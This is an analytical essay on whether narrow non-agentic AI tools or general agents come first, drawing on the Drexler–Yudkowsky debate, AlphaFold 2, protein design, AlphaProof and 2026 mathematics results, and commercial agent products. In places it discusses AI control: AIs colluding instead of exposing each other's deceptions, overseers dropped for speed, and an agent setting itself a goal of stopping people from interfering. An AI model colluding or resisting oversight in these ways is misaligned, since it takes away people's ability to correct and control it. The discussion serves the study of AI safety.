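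Yudkowsky doubted that any such arrangement would control AIs much smarter than people. If 20 of them could all do better by cooperating, he thought there was "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect". He also objected that, even if they never cooperate, AIs that look for each other's deceptions have to think about minds and deception, which the AI in his own proposal must avoid. Developers therefore can't simply combine the two proposals.

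Another commenter thought that copies of the same model were reasonably likely to collude. Drexler answered that designers should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. He has since argued that large language models can readily play the different roles. This would make his scheme much easier to build, but the parts would then be general models that share a great deal of knowledge. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument about collusion and describes question-answering AIs as non-agentic parts of larger "AI agencies", so the whole might be more agentic than its parts.

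Yudkowsky also asked what such weak systems could do to stop stronger AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to help people design strong physical defences, build them quickly and test them in mock attacks. The defenders would move first and could gather as many resources as they liked. A stronger AI could then do little, whatever it planned. This would be a pivotal task if it worked, but Drexler gave only an outline, and some of the defences might have to act faster than people can decide. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he accepts that speed can favour direct AI control in tasks such as missile defence, though he expects people to keep control of strategy.

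Drexler wrote there that broad AI services at a superintelligent level "will (or readily could)" come before agents at that level. To support the claim that the services could be built first, he argued that any technology capable of producing a self-improving agent could produce them instead. The claim that they will be built and deployed first also depends on developers having little practical reason to build such agents. Drexler thought they had surprisingly little, because customers care about getting the service. But he also thought somebody would probably build one eventually unless others actively prevented it, since so many people want to.

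### Physics, minds and laboratory work

One commenter asked Yudkowsky how confident he was that this kind of nanotechnology was physically possible. He replied, "We basically know it's possible", citing living things, physics and existing design work. Fairly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, and he was confident that engineers could use much stronger covalent bonds instead. He said the resulting machines would be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. The commenter agreed that blindly self-replicating machines seemed possible, but thought that machines able to seek out computer processors might be much harder to build. That is a good objection to the GPU example, but we can't tell whether it applies to the task Yudkowsky has in mind, because he won't name it.

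The same commenter asked why anyone should assume that an AI can design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about minds. Yudkowsky's reply dealt only with the physics. But people may notice the machines, resist them or try to copy them, and a design that ignores those reactions could easily fail. The developers could perhaps anticipate them and give the AI a purely technical specification, such as how small and how fast the machines must be. The plan would then depend on the developers' skill at strategy as well as the AI's skill at chemistry.

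Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was overlooking the intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably robotic, they would take. The commenter argued that even a superintelligence could not skip the research by using published papers to simulate the nanoscale accurately. The papers come from different laboratories with different equipment and technicians, and many possible realities fit such weak data. A superintelligence could list them all and still not know which was true. Better reasoning should reduce the number of experiments needed, but this argument is a reason to doubt that it can eliminate them.

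### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is probably the most successful AI system confined to a single science. It also gives some evidence about how much laboratory work an AI can replace. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that after decades of effort, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

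DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. To predict a new structure, the program compares the protein's sequence of amino acids with related sequences. *Starting at Go*, a paper on the field's history, explains that when amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart in the chain. One part of the network, the Evoformer, uses such patterns to work out how the amino acids relate to one another in space. The other part turns these relationships into a three-dimensional model. The network then feeds its output back in three times to refine the model, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

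AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates for the protein's heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) and a confidence score for each amino acid, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*. It doesn't choose which protein to study or act on the result, so it is narrow and non-agentic.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 in 2020. CASP is a competition, held every two years since 1994, in which entrants predict protein structures that other scientists are still measuring. Neither the entrants nor the assessors know the answers when the predictions come in. One of the main scores, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) If these were 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%, the score would be 82.

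CASP also ranks the groups by a total score that rewards outperforming the other entrants. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, the Baker group, scored 92.1, though this doesn't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.6 times as accurate. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the entries, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

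A specialised system came first here partly because the problem suited one. The public archive supplied many questions with known answers, and CASP scored every group by the same clear measure. An agent would have had few useful actions to take without a laboratory. But these advantages weren't enough, since CASP had existed for more than twenty years before AlphaFold succeeded. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s until 2016, with difficult proteins remaining intractable, and then significant gains in 2018 and especially 2020.

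Those gains came from deep learning and from a laboratory that made the problem a priority. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018, and the paper on its successor, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), lists 34 authors. A system this capable probably could not have been built much earlier than 2020. Both parts of AlphaFold 2 are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, so neglect can't have delayed a system of this design by more than about three years.

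### Protein design in 2026

Designing a useful protein is a different problem from predicting the shape of an existing one. Protein designers have come close to solving the design problem for binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. One AI model generates a shape that should fit the target, and another picks a sequence that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then estimates whether the design would bind, before anyone makes it. This process is much like Drexler's design service, in which separate narrow components propose designs and check them.

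Naughton writes in *How to Design Antibodies* that no tool could reliably design original antibodies a year earlier, but that several companies now report high success rates and some open-source tools perform similarly. Rosetta Commons' *Deep Learning’s Impact on de novo Protein Design* (2026) lists successful designs for proteins that bind to the Covid-19 virus's spike protein and to common allergens. It describes designing proteins for particular functions as the current frontier, and designing proteins that change shape in a controlled way as an emerging area of research.

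Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design than binders. The efficiencies of some leading designs range from 180 to 53,000 per molar per second, depending on the reaction, and reactions with high energy barriers are still a challenge. Even a good binder is a long way from a useful product. The trade journal IPT writes that "a binder is not a drug", since a drug also has to be safe and work in a patient's body.

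General agents now use these narrow systems as tools. Claude, Anthropic's general model, used open-source protein models to produce 1,440 binder designs in one campaign, and laboratory tests gave reliable measurements for 1,320 of them. Human researchers in early campaigns had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders. Better models have therefore greatly reduced the laboratory work in this field, but somebody still has to make and test the proteins.

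In protein science, the narrow non-agentic systems came first, and the general agent later used them. This arrangement gives up the confinement that Yudkowsky wanted. The protein models contain no information about minds, but Claude, which decides how to use them, was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

### From protein structures to a pivotal task

AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures far better than any person can, but structure prediction would be a small part of a nanotechnology-only system's job. That system would also have to invent new machines, work out how people could make the first ones with existing equipment, and predict how the machines would behave outside a laboratory. The machines would have to finish the pivotal task before anyone stopped them. Predicting a structure is an early step even in developing one new drug, and a new drug would not prevent a dangerous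 AI.

The methods behind AlphaFold 2 may not carry over to nanotechnology either. AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures and from the results of evolution, and machines that have never existed offer no equivalent data. A CASP for nanomachines could not score a prediction until somebody had built the machine. The alternative is to calculate everything from physics. *Starting at Go* recounts how researchers gradually realised that this would not give atomic accuracy for proteins without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

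This strengthens the objection about laboratory work, but an engineer can choose stiff, simple parts that are easier to calculate, whereas AlphaFold 2 had to predict whatever shapes evolution had produced. It is hard to say how much that choice would help before anyone has built such a machine.

The missing data may have to come from experiments. If people run them, the system can stay non-agentic, but the work may be slow. An AI in charge of a robotic laboratory would be faster but much more agentic. If Yudkowsky is right that AGI will be limited to a few actors for only a short time, developers would be under great pressure to let the AI run the laboratory.

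### Who would pay for it

AlphaFold 2 had a rich owner, Alphabet, and no need to hide its purpose. It brought DeepMind scientific prestige, including a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it has commercial uses. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, is one of the antibody-design companies that Naughton names. A nanotechnology-only system built for a single secret use would have no customers and no results to publish. If its backers announced the purpose, governments would probably try to stop the project or take it over.

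A company could sell nanotechnology designs for many uses, but it would have good reasons to build a less confined system. Customers would want to describe what they need in ordinary language and get advice on regulations and rival products. These features would make the product easier to sell, but they require an AI that understands people, which weakens the confinement.

A confined system might also be harder to build. One commenter on Drexler's post agreed that bounded systems could be powerful enough, but doubted that careful developers could find them before less careful ones built something more integrated. The commenter guessed that doing so would take at least 100 times the resources going into general systems, and compared it to designing an organism's DNA from scratch instead of breeding animals. If a general system cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the confined one would cost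 at least $100 billion, which is too much for almost any donor.

The commenter gave no calculation for the factor of 100, and AlphaFold 2 suggests that it is much too high for a problem with good data and a clear score. Nanotechnology has neither, so the cost could lie almost anywhere between AlphaFold 2's cost and the commenter's estimate. One wealthy donor might be able to fund a project at the lower end. Towards the upper end, the most likely funder is a government that sees the project as a matter of national defence, and that government would probably want the system to have more than one application.

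Without such a payer, the confined system could go unbuilt indefinitely. Meanwhile, companies will keep improving general agents, which can use whatever specialised design tools exist. If nanotechnology turns out to be the way to do a pivotal task, the first system anyone uses for it will more likely be a general agent with narrow tools, even if a confined system could have been built years earlier.

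## Mathematics: specialised provers and general models

Developers have tried both specialised systems and general models on the same mathematical problems, so mathematics shows which kind succeeded first. Mathematics suits specialised systems well because a program can check a proof without a laboratory, so a system can practise on millions of problems and learn which of its attempts worked. A specialised system reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a year before general models did. General models then caught up, and the most prominent claims of new mathematics in 2026 come from them.

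### How AlphaProof finds proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover that DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof starts from a statement and proceeds by tactics, short commands that each change what is left to prove. When nothing is left, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

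This makes proving a theorem resemble a board game in which each tactic is a move. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search program tries the promising tactics and explores the best sequences further. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. A split into parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics scores −7, while a split into two parts that need 5 each scores −5, although both need 10 more tactics in total. This rule encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

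DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Most of its ability came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. This training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, turned about 1 million ordinary problems into around 80 million formal ones. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This phase used computation equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

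For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions. It solved 43.7% of past non-geometry IMO problems with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training, a thousand times as much computation.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

The IMO is a competition for school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, another specialised DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below the gold threshold.

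AlphaProof did not work under the students' conditions. It needed two to three days for each problem it solved, and experts first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems also required finding an answer before proving it. For these, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. So the specialised prover already relied on a general model, both for its training problems and for guessing answers.

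In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level results from general reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to a post by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted on Willison's weblog, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists independently graded each proof and agreed on a total of 35 out of 42. Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

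TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* pointed out that outsiders could not properly verify the result while the model was unreleased. It also noted that OpenAI had claimed that an earlier model scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, but that Epoch AI, the research institute behind the set, had measured about 10%. OpenAI did post its IMO proofs, so mathematicians could check the arguments but not how the model had produced them.

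Google's result has better support because, according to IT-Online, the IMO's own coordinators graded and certified it by the criteria they use for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result for Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The model also scored 35, and Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that it worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Google DeepMind had entered two specialised systems in 2024 and replaced them with one general model in 2025.

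Specialised provers were still keeping up at this point. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. But general models had improved very quickly. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published in November 2025, still says that the IMO "has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs", which by then had been out of date for almost four months.

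### From contest problems to open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, and so do the problems in FrontierMath. On Tier 4, its hardest part, the best AI system scored about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problem set in between, but errors in the old problems could explain only part of such a large rise.

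Open problems are harder, and it can be difficult even to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listing the problems marks one as open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

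Later claims were more substantial. After a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on other long-standing problems. The problems came from fields such as group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at its public prices.

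OpenAI chose these ten successes to present. In its FrontierMath Erdős run, Epoch fixed the problems and the budget in advance, and AI solved only 2 of the 68 open problems (about 3%). That rate is a much better guide to what happens when someone gives a model an open problem, though it is less informative about what a model could do with a larger budget.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased general model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof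 of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science.

Checking has gone more slowly. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that OpenAI found in that first day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. Many of the results have proofs in Lean, but an independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his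 favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

The best-known claim is older and more disputed. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, and then about $15 million worth of computing power. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation were true, people would have contributed much more to this result than to the other manuscripts.

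### How agentic the systems were

Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, and it chooses one action after another to reach a goal. But all its actions are Lean tactics, so it is agentic only in the way a chess engine is. It is fairly close to the shallow prover Yudkowsky imagined for the ABC conjecture.

The 2025 gold-medal models were more general and took fewer actions. OpenAI's had no tools, so it could only read a problem and write a proof. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a model that breaks a problem into steps, checks its work and changes its approach. That is a search for something that works, which Yudkowsky considers dangerous, but the model could affect the world only through the text it produced.

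By 2026, developers often ran general models in a loop with tools. On Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a test of 100 graduate-level and advanced undergraduate theorems, a model can take up to 40 turns to search Lean's library and run code before it submits a proof. Some models do badly because they cannot manage the loop, so a low score does not always mean weak mathematics. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submits is correct, but it scores only 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting one.

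Google's AI co-mathematician goes further in the same direction, giving a mathematician a workspace in which several AI agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs. It is harder to judge how independently OpenAI's model worked in producing its 722 manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure, but OpenAI did not publish its prompts. People at the company chose the problems and decided which results to release.

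More agency was useful, but a general model reached Olympiad gold with almost none. Ngo hoped that the first AI able to do a hard task might be "not very" agentic, and this was true for this task, although the system was not narrow.

### Why general models caught up

Cost is probably a large part of the explanation. AlphaProof's main training was useful only for proving theorems, whereas a general model's training also pays for programming, writing and everything else its customers do. Suppose that a general model costs $2 billion to train and mathematicians account for 1% of its use. Their share of the cost is $20 million. A specialised prover that costs $50 million is 40 times cheaper to train, but it costs two and a half times as much for each mathematician it serves, if the same number use it. (All of these figures are invented.)

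Mathematicians may also already have access to a general model. They can give it a problem in English, then ask about an old paper, and have it write up the result as a draft article. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. A specialised prover has to be better by enough to be worth learning, and the early ones needed someone who could write Lean.

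Anyone considering a specialised project has to compare it with the general models that will exist when it is finished. Suppose that general models solve 40% of a set of problems and improve by 25 percentage points a year, while a specialised team expects to reach 85% in two years. The team's system would more than double today's score but still fall short of general models, which would by then solve 90%. A sensible funder might turn the team down even though its system would have worked, and general models would then come first partly because people expected them to.

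There are technical reasons too. Almost all mathematics exists only in ordinary language, which a general model can learn from directly. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts, while research also requires inventing new ones. A system that has learned from the whole literature may be better at inventing concepts than one that has practised mainly on formal problems. If so, general models might still have come first had specialised provers received the same funding, and neglect would explain less of the order.

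It isn't possible to tell from the record how much each reason contributed. DeepMind chose to enter Gemini instead of AlphaProof in 2025, but it is unknown how good AlphaProof would have become with another year of the same investment.

### Formal proof and its checker

Specialised provers kept their lead over general models longest on problems that required a proof in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* lists two systems built for Lean, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It also reports that Aristotle and AxiomProver had each formalised solutions to open Erdős problems. By Logical Intelligence's own figures, on its *Aleph Prover* page, its prover proved 14 of 41 theorems from research papers, while the best general models of spring 2026 proved 7.

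By the end of October, ProofBench showed no such lead.

| System | Kind | Theorems proved | Average cost per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 |
| AlephProver | Specialised | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 99% | $1.71 |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 86% | Not recorded |

The conditions differed somewhat, mostly in the specialised systems' favour. Both could prove separate helper results first, and Aristotle could search the web. AlephProver first scored 99% and reached 100% only after its makers asked for a larger budget. Several systems now score at or near the maximum, so the test can no longer show which is best.

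Specialised provers may still do better on harder tests. The public leaderboard on Lean's website uses difficult theorems, most of which already have a published proof in ordinary language. A specialised prover from ByteDance led in June with 45 solved, and by late November Axiom Prover, from the start-up Axiom Math, led with 264. Developers submit their own solutions, though, so a general model gets no score unless its developer enters it. Specialised provers also have funders. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names four start-ups that focus on mathematics and quotes Jeremy Avigad, a specialist in computer-aided reasoning, who says companies see mathematical precision as a key to general intelligence.

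The Lean kernel is much less likely to become obsolete than any of these provers. It is narrow and non-agentic, since it only accepts or rejects proofs. A better general model does not replace it, because the kernel lets people trust a proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. The kernel becomes more useful as models produce more proofs that nobody has time to read.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a mistranslation can yield a valid proof of the wrong theorem. To prevent this, Vals AI had specialists write the statements for ProofBench and others review them. Someone also has to decide what counts as a proof. Vals AI at first rejected proofs that rely on running compiled code, which require people to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, but later accepted them.

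### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

Trusting only a small checker would be very attractive for a pivotal task whose result a program could check. Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics offered such a task. After debating him, Ngo wrote up his own side and observed that AIs far less general than people had expected had solved chess, Go and protein folding. He expected this to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem", and thought it no coincidence that only nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact.

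The Riemann hypothesis is the unproved conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Even if every claim in the 722 manuscripts is correct, none of them stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view but only weak evidence for it, because new theorems in pure mathematics rarely have practical effects within weeks.

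A better reason to agree with him is that a proof solves a practical problem only after someone has stated the problem formally. People have done this for some software, including a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will not destroy the world" as a theorem. Nanomachinery would act on the world directly, but no program could confirm beforehand that a design was safe.

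Yudkowsky's distinction between the two problems is less reassuring when the same system works on both. The best AI mathematician is a general model that can also discuss chemistry and write software, so mathematics did not continue Ngo's trend of surprisingly narrow systems. If provers like AlphaProof had stayed ahead, the best system might have been useless for anything besides mathematics.

That doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view that an AI which becomes good enough at one hard science will be good at others. OpenAI and Google trained their models on many subjects, so the models' breadth may not have come from their mathematics. AlphaProof would be a fairer test, because it was trained almost entirely on code and mathematics, but it can only output steps in Lean.

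## Commercial products: from answering questions to acting

Companies that build general models depend on what they can sell, and since 2022 their main products have changed from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out work. Each time a more agentic product came out, people could already use a less agentic model or could do so from the same day, but hardly anyone used it for the long tasks that agents now do.

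### What each product added

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered one message at a time. It could write a program but not run it, so the user had to copy the code, run it and paste any error message back into the chat.

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer, released AutoGPT, a free program that put OpenAI's models in a loop. The user typed in a few goals. AutoGPT prompted the model for a plan and a next command, such as a web search or a change to a file. It then ran the command and included the result in its next prompt. It also saved notes, because the model retained nothing between prompts. The user had to approve each command unless they switched approval off.

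AutoGPT had a loop, tools and a memory, but it wasn't much use because it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. The models behind it had learned to continue text and to give answers people liked, and this prepared them poorly for jobs with hundreds of steps.

Developers then trained models on such jobs. A model attempts a task in a practice environment, such as a copy of a software project, and the training reinforces the sequences of actions that worked. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a model trained this way to operate a web browser. It processed screenshots, clicked and typed, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined a browser with a command line, so it could research a subject online and build a spreadsheet from what it found.

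Anthropic's products changed in the same way. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), the company presented Claude in March 2023 as an assistant for writing, summarising, answering questions and coding. Claude Code, its coding agent, became generally available in May 2025. By late 2026 Anthropic also sold Claude Cowork, an agent for businesses. It filed to go public in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes the company's next aim as millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last weeks.

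### Whether the earlier models could have done the work

OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before AutoGPT appeared, and GPT-4o eight months before Operator. When Anthropic first showed Claude Code, in February 2025, anyone could use the same model as an ordinary chatbot.

When an agent is only a model with a loop and tools, a person can take the place of the loop and tools, and the model can still do the same work. In a made-up example, an agent fixes a bug by running 150 commands at 6 seconds each, which takes 15 minutes. A person could instead ask the chatbot for each command, run it and paste back the output. This might add 40 seconds per command, or 100 minutes in total. The model reads the same text and gives the same commands, so it fixes the bug either way. Hardly any programmer would work like this for long, so the agent is the first system anyone really uses for the job.

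The person in this example only does slowly what an automated loop would do, running the model's commands and reporting the results, though they can refuse a command that looks dangerous. A model would do much worse if it had to write a large program in one answer, with nobody to run it and report the errors.

Training on multi-step tasks makes the comparison harder. A patient person relaying messages to the GPT-4 of 2023 would have got stuck about where AutoGPT did, because the model lacked an ability that developers later produced partly by training models to act. Training on questions and answers alone might have produced it too. A model without tools reached Olympiad gold, which suggests as much for mathematics, but this seems less likely for software, where running the code shows what is wrong with it. Companies that already sell working agents have little reason to test whether training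 on questions and answers would have been enough.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Some people expected developers to stop at systems that answer questions. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute) for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had been asked to assess the institute.

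His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In the part of his post reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best maximise some quantity, given their data. The tool then displays the result, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps and leave out the instruction to act. Since almost all software could already run as a tool, he believed this ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

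People had told him that teams would choose agents to gain power before their rivals. He answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such programmers. This doesn't describe what happened very well, since large companies sell agents openly and their customers regard the agents as office software.

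But Karnofsky did anticipate one way autonomy would grow. He suggested that developers could let a tool collect more of its own data over time by dropping particular human review steps once those had gone well. Claude Code's permissions work similarly. The program prompts the user for approval before it runs a command, and a user who is tired of approving harmless commands can turn off those prompts.

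Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without anyone's approval. A computer reallocates memory without checking with its user, and a trading program places its orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. Designers keep a person involved when the person's advice helps enough to justify it, and often it doesn't.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful tool would be as simple as Google Maps. Mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to find a method for solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves and to prove that some positions need that many. A planner that improved on human solutions to problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs. He expected such a planner to look much like an agent on the inside.

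Karnofsky was right about the order, because the first general models in wide public use were tools. However, the easy separation he relied on also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, as Ucar argued about oracles. One commenter on the reprinted objection pointed out that whoever has the technology for a tool AGI will also have it for an agent, and that people will still want agents. Another commenter, a system administrator writing under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described routinely letting a script act with as little human input as possible once it answered a question reliably. The administrator had made many errors before learning how to do this without the script causing problems.

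### Two reasons why tools become agents

The fullest case against relying on tools is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. It argues that agents will earn more than tools and also be more intelligent.

Agents earn more because people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The gain from removing the overseer grows as the program gets faster. Suppose a decision takes 10 minutes, five for the program and five for the overseer. Removing the overseer doubles the speed. If a faster program needs only half a minute, the decision takes 5.5 minutes with the overseer and 0.5 without, so removing the overseer makes it 11 times as fast.

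People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes a form of chess in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

This argument is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in trading or war. It is weaker for a building design or a drug trial, where an extra day of human review hardly matters. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

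Second, Gwern argues that acting helps a system learn and think. A system can get more from the same computation if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a question, which outside sources to consult and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can act when that helps and otherwise just answer, as a tool would. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

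However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly. One of his examples is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold 2 uses attention and is non-agentic. Another example, choosing training data, also happens inside a developer's computers. These examples show that a system benefits from making choices while it computes. Only the experiments and the outside sources give a developer a reason to let the system act in the world. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which will first be good enough for a given task.

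Products so far also suggest that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict existing text. Every agent described above started as a model trained this way and was later trained on multi-step tasks. A non-agentic model could therefore be nearly as intelligent as the agent made from it, even if it is much less convenient.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, adds a pressure that Gwern leaves out: systems solve hard problems better when they set themselves sub-goals. A system migrating a company's database can work backwards from the finished migration to the tests it must pass, and then to the copies it must make first. Herd is right that this is useful, but a model can also do it in writing alone, as the Olympiad models did when they broke proofs into steps. Setting sub-goals becomes dangerous when the system can act on one that nobody asked for, such as preventing people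 from interfering with the project.

In the 2023 forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI was much more general than supporters of tools had expected but "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo (2023), a forecaster, thought the default path led to agents. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions or learn as they went, and people had not coordinated to slow agents down. Coding agents can already take long series of actions, with more than a year of the five left.

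### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much agents could be worth to a whole economy. In its Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In its Agent World, AI can replace them and make more copies of itself. The report models output roughly as follows:

Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

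Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If there are as many agents as people and each agent does the work of three people, total labour quadruples, and output grows by a factor of 4^0.65, or about 2.5, with the same machines and technology. Agents also do research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive.

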